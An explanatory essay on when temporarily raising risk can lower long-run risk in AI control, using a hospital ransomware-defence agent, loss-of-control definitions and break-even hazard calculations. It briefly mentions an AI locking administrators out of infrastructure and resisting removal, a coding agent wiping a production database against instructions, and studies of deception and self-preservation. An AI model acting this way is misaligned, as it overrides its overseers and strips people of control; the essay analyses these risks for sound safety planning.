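# When a temporary rise in risk can be justified to reduce long-run risk in AI control

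## The decision and why control loosens during a crisis

AI control means keeping an AI system within limits that people set, even when nobody can be sure how it will behave. Normally the aim is to keep risk low at every moment. That may be impossible in a crisis, when every option carries some risk and the one that looks safest for the next hour can prove the most dangerous over the next week. An organisation or government may then consider a *temporary rise in risk*, a deliberate increase in the chance of serious harm that should end at a stated time or event. For example, it might give an AI system more freedom to act, or put people and countermeasures on higher alert.

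In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that can act by itself) to defend its computer network. When the agent detects ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment), it must get approval from a member of the security staff before disconnecting the infected machine. One night, ransomware reaches a new machine every three minutes, and the one person on duty needs ten minutes for each approval. After an hour, the attack has reached twenty machines and the agent has disconnected six. The other fourteen are still connected and can infect more.

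Hospitals already get advice to shorten that delay. Journal of AHIMA's *AI Agents Are Changing Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Organizations*, written for people who manage health records, recommends tools that automatically isolate compromised devices, on the grounds that defenders can get ahead only by cutting the time between detection and containment.

### Four choices and their risks

A *permission* is an action that an AI system may take, with or without a person's approval. A *permission level* is one step on a scale of what an agent may do alone, with approval, or not at all. In this hospital group, isolating a machine is on the middle level, so the agent needs approval to do it. The first choice is to move it up a level, so that the agent can isolate machines without approval.

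The immediate danger is a false alarm. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for fixing the conditions under which a cyber-defence agent may act, describes a hypothetical case. An agent sees many files being renamed on a critical server, so it disconnects the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes the account the server runs under. But the renaming is an approved data migration, and the agent's response causes an outage. In a hospital, that server might hold medication orders. *SecODD* proposes that the agent wait for two independent signs of ransomware, and that its authority be suspended after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical machine. Both remedies sacrifice some of the speed that expanding the agent's permissions was meant to provide.

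Fast isolation also doesn't fully resolve an attack. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defender, points out that blocking an attacker's path leaves the underlying threat in place, and that a stolen password can remain usable after every visible trace of the theft is gone. The higher permission only gives people time to remove the threat themselves.

The second choice is to raise *readiness*, meaning how quickly people, systems or countermeasures can act once someone gives the order. Emergency services and armed forces grade it in formal alert levels. Here the group could call in more approvers and tell the wards to get paper records out. Each approval takes ten minutes and there is a new infection every three minutes, so the group needs at least four approvers working in parallel, and more if the spread speeds up. But people who have just woken up approve things they should have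 questioned, and calling them in takes staff away from other work. If the attack drags on, the approvers tire and the gain shrinks.

Leaving things as they are adds no new danger but does not reduce the existing danger. The approval rule may not survive anyway. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build, defend and test software, argues that requiring approval for each action at such speeds gives only the appearance of control, and that organisations would drop the requirement in practice. It proposes that an accountable person decide beforehand which actions the machine may take at speed and within what limits, allowing only actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. That time might be a day for an office laptop but a minute for a machine that monitors a patient, so the same action may qualify on one ward but not on another. An organisation that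 has not listed the permitted actions beforehand must do so during the attack.

The fourth choice is to withdraw the agent. This removes the risk that it will make mistakes or that the attacker has taken control of it, and the case for withdrawal is strong if staff suspect the agent itself. But staff must then find and isolate machines by hand, which is slower, while the ransomware spreads as fast as before.

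Comparing these choices requires four terms for risk over time. The *hazard rate* is the chance of the feared harm per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. *Cumulative risk* is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, so a choice can raise the hazard rate for an hour and still lower cumulative risk for the week. *State risk* grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, so every hour with fourteen infected machines on the network adds some. *Transition risk* comes from making a change, however long the situation before or after it lasts. For example, someone who rewrites the agent's rules at two in the morning may write them wrongly.

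Raising the permission creates a one-time risk that the switch itself goes wrong, and each hour of unsupervised isolation then adds its own chance of a false alarm. The end date matters because this second risk builds up over time. A *compensatory measure*, an extra safeguard used while another is relaxed or out of service, can limit the harm from false alarms. For example, the hospital could post a technician whose only task is to reconnect any machine that a ward reports as wrongly cut off.

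### What it means to lose control

The hospital group is losing control of its network even though it has nearly complete control of its agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that achieving goals requires a loop of three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. The loop must also run fast enough for its surroundings. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, even if its sensor and heater work. In the hospital, the agent senses the infection promptly and could intervene promptly, but the decision-making is delayed.

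On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on who holds it and over what. Raising the permission gives up some control over the agent to regain some over the network. Giving up that control is a *loosening of control*, a reduction in people's ability to see, constrain, correct or stop what an AI system does, short of losing that ability altogether. Control can also loosen without anyone choosing it. An approver with fourteen requests waiting reads each one less carefully than an approver with one, even though the written rule has not changed.

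Definitions differ on when loosened control becomes loss of control. The Loss of Control Playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions and found that even the two with the broadest expert backing differ. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the International AI Safety Report, it means systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would meet the first definition, read literally, but not the second, because people regained control easily.

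Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They grade events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate.

| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios |
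|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain; losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

The $1.4 billion threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 United States assessment of national risks. The authors do not count deviation as loss of control. One of their bounded cases resembles the hospital example. In that case, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal.

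The scale is coarse for one hospital group. A false isolation that kills a patient would count as a deviation, because its monetary cost falls far below the line. The paper also uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, and acknowledges that money is an imperfect proxy. The plot therefore cannot separate a grave event that ends quickly from a milder one that nobody can stop, a distinction needed by anyone weighing a *temporary* rise in risk. It is still useful to ask how bad an event is and how hard it is to stop, without the dollar figures.

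Stix and colleagues describe a more directly relevant idea, the "state of vulnerability". They distinguish an AI system's permissions from its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities in its surroundings through which it can affect the world. The hospital agent's network connection to every machine is an affordance, while its permissions determine whether it may use that connection unasked. A state of vulnerability exists when a sufficiently capable system has, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst is a malfunction, which may be misalignment, where the system's goals depart from what people intended, or "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault of a kind nobody foresaw.

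Raising a permission can therefore create danger long before anything goes wrong. If a night passes without incident, that shows only that no catalyst appeared that night. Stix and colleagues go further, arguing that a society that stays in such a state will very probably suffer a loss of control eventually, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction.

That argument is theoretical and doesn't give a rate. "Sooner or later" might mean a month or a century, and whether an hour of extra permission is reckless or trivial depends on which. The conclusion also assumes that the state lasts. If the hospital does take the permission back at dawn, it has been exposed for only one night. But the hospital may not take it back. The playbook predicts that economic and strategic pressure will push permissions upward over time, and the savings from an agent that needs no night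 shift are one such pressure.

### How conflict loosens control

*Escalation* is the worsening of an incident or conflict, so that the stakes rise and there is less time to decide. The ransomware attack is escalation inside one deployment, where a single organisation owns the agent, can read its logs, and can restore the old rules on its own authority. Escalation between rivals, such as two states or a government and an armed group, differs because each side responds to the other's precautions. If one state lets its air-defence system fire without approval, its neighbour may see this as preparation for an attack and cut its own decision time in response. The first state then cannot safely reverse the change alone, even if it meant the change to last only a week. The two kinds can also coincide, as when one side in a war attacks the other's hospitals with ransomware.

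In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether armed conflicts other than direct war between great powers make loss of control over AI more harmful or more likely. These conflicts include civil wars, proxy wars, and wars that involve smaller states or armed groups. They describe three ways this could happen.

The first reason control may loosen in a war is pressure to deploy, because delay becomes more dangerous and resources become scarce. Testing a system and correcting its goals takes time and money, so a side that fears defeat may skip some of this work and use the system in command, logistics or intelligence anyway. A rushed system is more likely to have goals its operators did not intend, and its position gives it information and influence. This argument assumes that safety work slows deployment or reduces capability, and that leaders fear losing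 the war more than they fear an unreliable system. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that either assumption always holds. Commanders may become more cautious in wartime, when a failure could be disastrous. The researchers are also unsure that war adds much to the pressure from ordinary competition between AI developers.

A crisis can also loosen control by leading governments to give wider powers to AI systems already in use. A threatened government values speed and autonomy more. A long war also leaves fewer officials to supervise the systems, and AI takes over work that people used to do. More access to information lets a misaligned system understand its situation better, and authority to issue commands lets it act on that understanding. When it no longer needs approval, people may take longer to notice signs that something is wrong. Kempkey and colleagues find this most convincing for fragile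 states in prolonged conflicts. The effect could shrink or even reverse where AI assists officials instead of replacing them and people keep the power to override it.

This route is closest to the hospital's first choice. The group would grant the power because it has too few people to supervise the agent, and the same shortage makes it less likely that anyone would notice the agent misusing that power.

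The last route makes problems harder to detect and stop. If leaders believe that early use of AI will bring a decisive advantage, they build it into systems that are hard to take apart, and the resulting failures may surface only years later. Wars also bring together many AI systems and people who never planned to work with one another, and their interactions can cause harm even when no single system is misaligned. An outside body that wanted to intervene would have to learn that something was happening in a war zone, show that an AI system was the cause, and then find someone with the access and authority to shut it down. Satellite images and AI-assisted analysis of public information may help with the first task but help little with the last, and Kempkey and colleagues suspect that divided authority is the larger problem.

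The paper calls the whole hypothesis the most speculative of its three (the others concern great-power war and terrorism) and puts no numbers on it, arguing that any figure would give false precision. All three routes also assume that smaller states and armed groups will get highly capable AI. The paper does give a decision-maker things to check. In the second and third routes together, a crisis strengthens the case for granting power while making it harder to find out that granting it was a mistake. A hospital can look for that pattern in its own staffing and logs whether or not the claim about wars is true.

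*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the authors rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would carry over to real use. The paper's overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and the authors warn against taking it to mean that the risk is low.

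Support varied considerably across the properties covered by the verdict. Strategic deception had the broadest support and remained weakly plausible under stricter standards. The two available studies of autonomous replication gave conflicting evidence. The evidence was, on balance, against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), but more generous grading reversed that result. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

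This review has two limits that matter to anyone relying on it in a crisis. First, it covers only AI systems released up to the middle of 2025. Kempkey and colleagues already cite a later loss-of-control incident, the July 2026 security breach that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Second, the review looks only at systems that actively work against human oversight. It leaves out cases in which people hand decisions over to AI systems, under pressure or out of trust, until they can no longer supervise those systems. A hospital that lets its agent isolate machines because nobody has time to approve each one is handing over decisions in this way, so it could learn little about its risk from a reassuring grade for deception or self-preservation.

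## Calculating whether more risk now means less risk overall

An organisation that can't measure how dangerous its AI agent is can still work out the conditions under which a temporary rise in risk would reduce overall risk. The calculation compares the cumulative risk of carrying on as now with the cumulative risk of accepting more danger for a while in the hope of less afterwards. The algebra is short, but the inputs are hard to estimate, and the assumed safer period may not follow.

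### From a hazard rate to a chance of survival

Cumulative risk, X, is the area under a graph of the hazard rate over the period considered. If the hazard rate is constant, X is simply the rate multiplied by the time. The chance of getting through the whole period without the harm, S, is then

S = exp(−X)

where exp(−X) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −X. The chance that the harm happens is 1 − S.

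*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, gives an example in which a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a total hazard of X = 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11%, slightly below 12%, because a catastrophe in March rules out a first catastrophe in June. The gap between X and the probability widens as X grows. Unlike a probability, X can exceed 1, and an X of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

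This formula suits harms that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control. But the hospital's agent might wrongly disconnect several machines in one night. For harms that can recur, X is the expected number of events, and exp(−X) is the chance of having none (provided that one event doesn't make the next more likely). Two areas can still be compared directly if the harms are similarly severe. If they aren't, each hazard must be weighted by the size of the loss, because wrongly disconnecting a patient monitor is worse than wrongly disconnecting an office laptop.

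The hazard rate must also include every way the harm could happen, which in the hospital means both the agent's mistakes and the ransomware. If letting the agent isolate machines without approval prevents more harm each hour than it causes, total risk falls immediately and there is no temporary rise to justify.

### The break-even test

Suppose the present hazard rate is h₀, and an organisation can take a step that raises it to h₁ for a time d. After that, the rate falls to h₂, which is below h₀, with probability p, and otherwise returns to h₀. The organisation cares about the total hazard over a horizon T.

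If it does nothing, cumulative risk is h₀·T. If it acts, it incurs h₁·d during the rise. For the remaining time, T − d, the hazard rate is h₂ with probability p and h₀ otherwise, which averages h₀ − p·(h₀ − h₂). Acting therefore gives an expected cumulative risk of

h₁·d + (T − d)·[h₀ − p·(h₀ − h₂)]

Acting is better when this total is smaller than h₀·T. Subtracting h₀·T from both sides and rearranging gives the test:

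(h₁ − h₀)·d < p·(h₀ − h₂)·(T − d)

The left side is the extra danger during the rise. The right side is the danger that the organisation can expect to avoid afterwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's system for monitoring its AI agents has a flaw, and each month there is a 0.5% chance that an agent does serious, irreversible damage before anyone notices. Replacing the monitor takes three months, during which the agents run with only partial monitoring and that chance rises to 2% a month. The new monitor should then lower it to 0.1% a month. The company is considering its risk over the next two years.

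| Choice | Calculation | Cumulative risk | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old monitor | 0.5% × 24 | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Replace it in 3 months, and it works | 2% × 3 + 0.1% × 21 | 0.081 | 7.8% |
| Replace it in 3 months, and it is no better | 2% × 3 + 0.5% × 21 | 0.165 | 15.2% |
| Replace it in 6 months, and it works | 2% × 6 + 0.1% × 18 | 0.138 | 12.9% |

A three-month replacement adds 0.045 of cumulative risk and saves 0.084 if it works. The company should therefore go ahead only if p exceeds 0.045 / 0.084, or about 54%. (Averaging the chances of survival, instead of the cumulative risks, gives 53%. The two methods diverge further when hazards are large.)

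If the work takes six months, the added risk doubles to 0.09, while the most risk the company can avoid falls to 0.072. Replacing the monitor is then a mistake even if the new one is certain to work. This is true once the work takes longer than about five months, so a project that looks worthwhile at three months can stop being worthwhile after an ordinary overrun.

The test also favors the company by leaving out two dangers. The first is that the switch itself could cause a disaster. A one-time 1% chance of disaster on the day of the changeover adds 0.01 to the left side and raises the required p from 54% to 65%. The second is that a failed attempt might not end with the old hazard rate restored. If the new monitor fails, nobody can reinstall the old one, and the agents keep running at 2% a month for the rest of the two years, the required p is about 90%. This second danger is realistic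 for permissions, given the upward pressure that Stix and colleagues predict.

### State risk and transition risk

A changeover brings a one-time danger, while a flawed monitor adds danger every month it stays in use. The first is a transition risk, also called a step risk, and the second is a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though it notes some earlier mentions. Asteroids are also a state risk, because if nobody can deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. This accumulation is a reason to leave a dangerous state soon. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, because the total doesn't usually depend on how long the transition takes.

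Delaying superintelligent AI gives safety research more time to reduce the risk from AI, but it also exposes humanity to other risks for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives an early break-even rule for this tradeoff. McAleese guessed that the transition risk from creating superintelligent AI stood at 50% in 2022 and would take about 50 years of steady research to remove, so each extra year of research would cut it by about one percentage point. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it adds less than one percentage point of risk from everything else that might destroy humanity in the meantime. Natural disasters alone would add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, far below that threshold, but dangerous technologies other than AI make the comparison closer.

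Gan applies the distinction to companies developing advanced AI. A model in use creates state risk because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates transition risk because nobody yet knows what it will do. If a company develops the same models more slowly, it adds months of state risk and leaves the transition risk unchanged. If it pauses, it takes on no new transition risk for the time being, but state risk continues.

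Safety research can reduce that continuing risk. In a companion model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of such research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The break-even test holds the hazard of doing nothing constant at h₀, so an organisation that would use the waiting time to make itself safer should instead compare acting with a baseline hazard that falls over time.

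In the same model, risk can also build up unevenly. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, with state and transition risk contributing equally. Three quarters of the cumulative risk falls in the last three months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes these figures as a scenario built from risk judgments, which come from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. But if risk does climb this steeply, an average hazard rate hides the months in which an increase would do the most damage.

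### Why moving faster can reduce state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress makes human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human welfare, more or less likely. Their simplest model contains only state risk, meaning that each level of technology, A, has a hazard rate, δ(A). Humanity passes through every level once on the way up. The rate may rise from one level to the next, as when people learn to engineer viruses, or fall, as when they learn to make vaccines.

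The usual way to find cumulative risk is to add up the hazard rate date by date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the variable and add it up level by level. The time that humanity spends at each level is one divided by the speed of progress there, so

X = ∫ δ(A) · (1 / speed at A) dA

Getting through a dangerous period faster is like driving faster along a road under a cliff that sheds rocks. The risk per minute depends on which stretch the car is on. A driver who goes twice as fast spends half as long on each stretch and so takes half the total risk, assuming speed itself causes no accidents.

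In this model, a faster pace lowers cumulative risk even when it brings on a more dangerous level sooner, because people also leave the dangerous levels sooner. People alive at the time would see the hazard rate go up and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the speed was a mistake.

The gain depends on how much risk is skipped. In a numerical example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard rate at 0.1% a year, rising by 2% a year. A sudden leap ten years ahead would remove about 0.011 of cumulative risk and raise humanity's chance of long-term survival from about 65% to just under 66%.

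This argument only works if cumulative risk is finite, which requires the hazard rate to eventually fall towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually, and temporarily speeding up progress doesn't change that. Stopping progress permanently doesn't help either, because any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, adds up without limit over an infinite future.

Second, the result concerns *acceleration*, meaning faster movement along the whole path, not a temporary jump to a higher level followed by a return to the old path. The effect of such a jump is the difference between the hazard rates at the two levels multiplied by the time spent at the higher level. If the higher level is more dangerous, the jump adds risk that no later reduction offsets.

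### Where the argument for speed breaks down

Speeding up helps less when the danger comes from making changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If progress goes twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level but faces a hazard rate 2^ζ times as high. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel exactly, as in economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where every new technology is another pull of the trigger. Pulling faster doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of pulls, so the only way to lower the risk is to stop. If ζ is less than 1, speeding up still lowers the total hazard, but if ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles it.

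In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. Web Smith goes further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, where he writes that slowing down "does not reduce long-term risk". But according to the passages he quotes from the paper, faster growth does increase transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, and the safest pace then has an upper limit.

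Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own result, in which safety improves on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. The hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and the safety factor shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2). If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls fast enough for cumulative risk, X, to be finite. With k = 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If acceleration pushes k above 1, the hazard rate no longer falls fast enough, so X becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

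The same thing can happen within two years. In the monitoring example, suppose the supplier will fix the old monitor after twelve months anyway, reducing the hazard rate to 0.1% a month. Waiting then gives a cumulative risk of 0.5% × 12 + 0.1% × 12, or 0.072. That is less than the 0.081 from replacing the monitor now, even if the replacement is certain to work. Replacing it now would be safer only if the supplier's fix were more than about 14 months away. A company that overlooks the fix would credit its own risky project with a reduction in risk that would have happened anyway.

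### Whether a safer period will follow

The philosopher David Thorstad raises the most basic doubt about arguments of this kind in Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and in a later paper, *High risk, low reward*. He questions the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity survives. People who think that risk is high usually attribute it to powerful new technology. But future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning seems to imply more danger later. Anyone who expects risk to fall therefore needs to explain what will reduce it.

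Thorstad shows that the value of reducing existential risk today depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20% a century and some action cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% a century, the action is worth 16 times the value of the present century. If the risk drops only to 1%, the action is worth 1.6 times that value. If the dangerous period instead lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth about 0.1 times that value, because humanity probably won't survive to reach the safe period.

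The economic answer to Thorstad is that growing wealth makes people safer. As a society gets richer, it values extra consumption less and has more to lose, so it spends more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall, in what economists call a Kuznets curve. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a later safe period but finds several weaknesses in an earlier version by Aschenbrenner. That version treated consumption as the source of danger, when the feared dangers come mainly from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. And the argument depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the expense to others.

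Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model does address part of it, because the hazard rate now depends directly on technology, but the problem of bad policy remains. They accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. The timing of the safe period in their simulation isn't evidence, because they chose the settings partly so that the hazard rate would start to fall about 25 years from now.

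Thorstad's doubt applies more strongly to a company or a hospital than to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model. In that model, catastrophe is certain if no safe period ever comes, so haste doesn't increase the long-run risk. But an organisation looking two years ahead increases its overall risk if it accepts extra danger and the safer period fails to arrive. In the monitoring example, its chance of serious harm then goes from 11.3% to 15.2%.

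### What a rise in permissions resembles

Raising an AI agent's permissions can speed up a recovery, or it can just leave an organisation in more danger for a while. In the hospital, the stage of recovery, from the first infection to a clean network, corresponds to the technology level. The change of variables then implies that if a higher permission multiplies the hazard rate (the danger per hour) by m and the speed of recovery by s, it multiplies cumulative risk over the rest of the recovery by m/s. Doubling the danger per hour therefore reduces cumulative risk only if the recovery goes more than twice as fast.

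The case for the permission depends on whether the agent's work shortens the attack. If the security staff use the time that isolation gives them to find and cancel the stolen password, the hospital recovers sooner. If they leave everything to the agent, s may be close to 1, and the hospital has only taken on more risk for the night. If the staff are waiting for a software patch that will arrive at six in the morning whatever they do, the permission is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes before then.

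A higher permission carries state risk while it is in force and transition risk each time someone raises or lowers it. State risk is a reason to withdraw the permission whenever the hospital doesn't need it, but transition risk is a reason to change it rarely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital raises the permission every evening for a month and lowers it every morning, and that each change has a 0.2% chance of causing a serious outage. Sixty changes add 0.12 to cumulative risk, as much as the company in the earlier example accumulates in two years with its flawed monitor. If the permission itself adds 0.1% a day, leaving it in place for the whole month would add 0.03, plus 0.004 for the two changes. Changing the permission twice a day is therefore more dangerous, unless the hospital can make the switch very reliable, for instance by automating and rehearsing it.

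The calculation depends heavily on whether the agent has held the permission before. Restoring access that it used safely last month mostly adds state risk. Granting a new kind of access for the first time is closer to training a new model, since nobody knows what the agent will do with it. Quickly returning to the old rules doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. If it created accounts or copied passwords, the danger from those remains, and h₂ has to include it.

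### Which estimates matter most

A decision-maker needs six estimates: the present hazard rate, the rate during the rise, the rate after it, the length of the rise, the time horizon, and the probability that the later fall happens. In the monitoring example, that probability must exceed 54% for the rise to reduce total risk. The table shows how this threshold changes when one of the other estimates is halved or doubled. "Never" means the rise increases total risk even if the later fall is certain.

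| Estimate | Value in the example | Required chance if halved | Required chance if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hazard rate, h₀ | 0.5% a month | Never | 16% |
| Raised hazard rate, h₁ | 2% a month | 18% | Never |
| Later hazard rate, h₂ | 0.1% a month | 48% | 71% |
| Length of the rise, d | 3 months | 25% | Never |
| Horizon, T | 24 months | Never | 25% |

The later hazard rate matters least of the five inputs, provided it is well below the present one, so a crisis is a poor time to argue about whether the new monitor will be five or ten times safer than the old one. A twofold error in any of the other four inputs can change the decision, and errors that large are likely when the inputs are judgments, as they are in McAleese's and Gan's models.

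It helps that only the ratios between hazard rates matter. Dividing both sides of the test by h₀ gives

p > (h₁/h₀ − 1)·d / [(1 − h₂/h₀)·(T − d)]

For this calculation, the company needs to know that the risk will be about four times as high during the work and a fifth as high afterwards, but not that its present risk is 0.5% a month. Engineers may be able to estimate such ratios from near misses, false alarms and tests, even if the harm itself has never happened. The company still needs the absolute rate to judge whether the danger during the rise is tolerable at all.

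The estimate of the present hazard rate deserves the most suspicion. Doubling it makes almost any rise in risk look sensible, and in an emergency the estimate often comes from the people who want to act. The horizon is also easy to manipulate. A manager who looks only one year ahead would reject the new monitor, while one who looks four years ahead would need just a 25% chance that it works. A long horizon is justified only if the improvement lasts that long. Even if the new monitor is certain to work, it has to stay effective for more than eleven months to make up for the three months of extra danger.

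The chance that risk will later fall is the hardest to estimate, because it is a forecast about something that doesn't exist yet. In practice, Thorstad's challenge means that the person proposing the rise should be able to name what will lower the risk and explain why the reduction won't happen without the rise. Expecting things to have calmed down by then doesn't meet that standard, but evidence that the new monitor caught 19 of 20 staged incidents, while the old one caught 8, comes much closer.

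The length of the rise is the only number the company can set for itself. If it puts the chance of success at 80%, the rise can last a little over four months before it adds more risk than it removes. The company can calculate this limit before it starts and compare it with how long its last few similar projects took.

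## Deciding whether to act now or wait

The break-even test compares acting now with never acting. An organisation can often wait and decide later instead. The current risk continues while it waits, but if it keeps the option to act open, it can decide with better information.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in a separate paper, worked out the value of keeping a choice reversible. Arrow and Fisher asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Someone who picks the option with the best average outcome will develop too often, because the averages leave out what people may learn before the next decision. The correct comparison adds this missing value, known as *option value*, to the reversible choice. This holds even for a decision-maker who has no particular dislike of risk.

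Suppose the hospital group is deciding whether to let its agent manage administrator accounts so that the agent can lock out intruders. The group could never be sure it had fully revoked this permission, because the agent might create accounts that the staff don't find. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the agent has a 60% chance of being reliable and preventing 10 hours of outages a week, and a 40% chance of being unreliable and causing 12. The group is looking two weeks ahead, and an outside tester will report after the first week whether the agent is reliable.

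| Choice | First week | Second week | Expected hours of outage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the permission now, for good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Wait a week, then grant it without a test | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wait a week, then grant it only if the agent passes | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Grant it now and withdraw it if the agent fails | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |

The test raises the value of waiting from 1.2 hours to 6, because the group then avoids a 40% chance of losing 12 hours. It adds nothing to the 2.4-hour value of a permanent grant, because the group could not act on a bad result. A manager who forgets about the test will grant the permission at once, since 2.4 hours is better than 1.2.

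The last row shows that waiting is worthwhile here only because the group might be unable to withdraw the permission. If the group were sure it could, it should grant the permission immediately, even though the agent is just as likely to be unreliable.

The example also assumes that the group will get the information whether or not it acts. If the staff can learn how the agent behaves only by letting it manage real accounts, they will learn nothing by waiting a week. They would do better to try the agent on a few accounts that they can rebuild.

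### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Waiting can also destroy options. Suppose an intruder will wipe the hospital's backups this week unless the agent gets the permission, and losing them would cause 5 hours of outages. Waiting for the test is then worth only 1 hour, compared with 2.4 hours for granting the permission now, so the group should grant it now. In this example, waiting is better only if it causes less than 3.6 hours of outages, the difference between 6 and 2.4.

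Keeping the present rules isn't always the cautious choice. In a ransomware attack, defenders can reconnect a machine that an AI agent wrongly isolated, but they may never recover files that the attacker encrypted. Between rival states, loosening control may be harder to undo, since neither side can safely tighten it again alone. Before deciding to wait, people should name what they expect to learn and which options they will have lost by then.

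### How much risk to accept before acting

Launching a superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than people, may be the largest irreversible choice of this kind. In 2021, Binder proposed a model of its timing that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calls minimalist. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, δ, each year and can launch the system at any time. After launch, humanity is safe for good if the system is aligned and dies out if it isn't.

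The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by p, the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the first number and, if safety research is progressing, raises p. It is worth waiting as long as p grows by a larger percentage each year than δ. If research cuts the launch risk by a constant fraction r each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

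δ / (δ + r)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, waiting reduces total risk until the launch risk falls to about 1%. Below that, another year of research removes less risk than the year of waiting adds.

The background risk depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears nuclear attack may estimate the danger to itself at 1% a year, and the same formula would then justify launching at a risk of about 9%. Binder worries that spreading a safety technique could backfire by persuading such a government to launch while the risk is still too high for humanity as a whole. This assumes that the government would otherwise have held back, whereas in the model it would only have launched later. A hospital under attack has a similar incentive to accept more danger from its agent, although much of that danger falls on patients.

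### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

Binder's model counts only the survival of humanity. Bostrom looks instead at how long people alive today can expect to live. He compares humanity, which already loses 170,000 people every day, to a heart patient considering an operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

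(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The size of the gain matters a great deal. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

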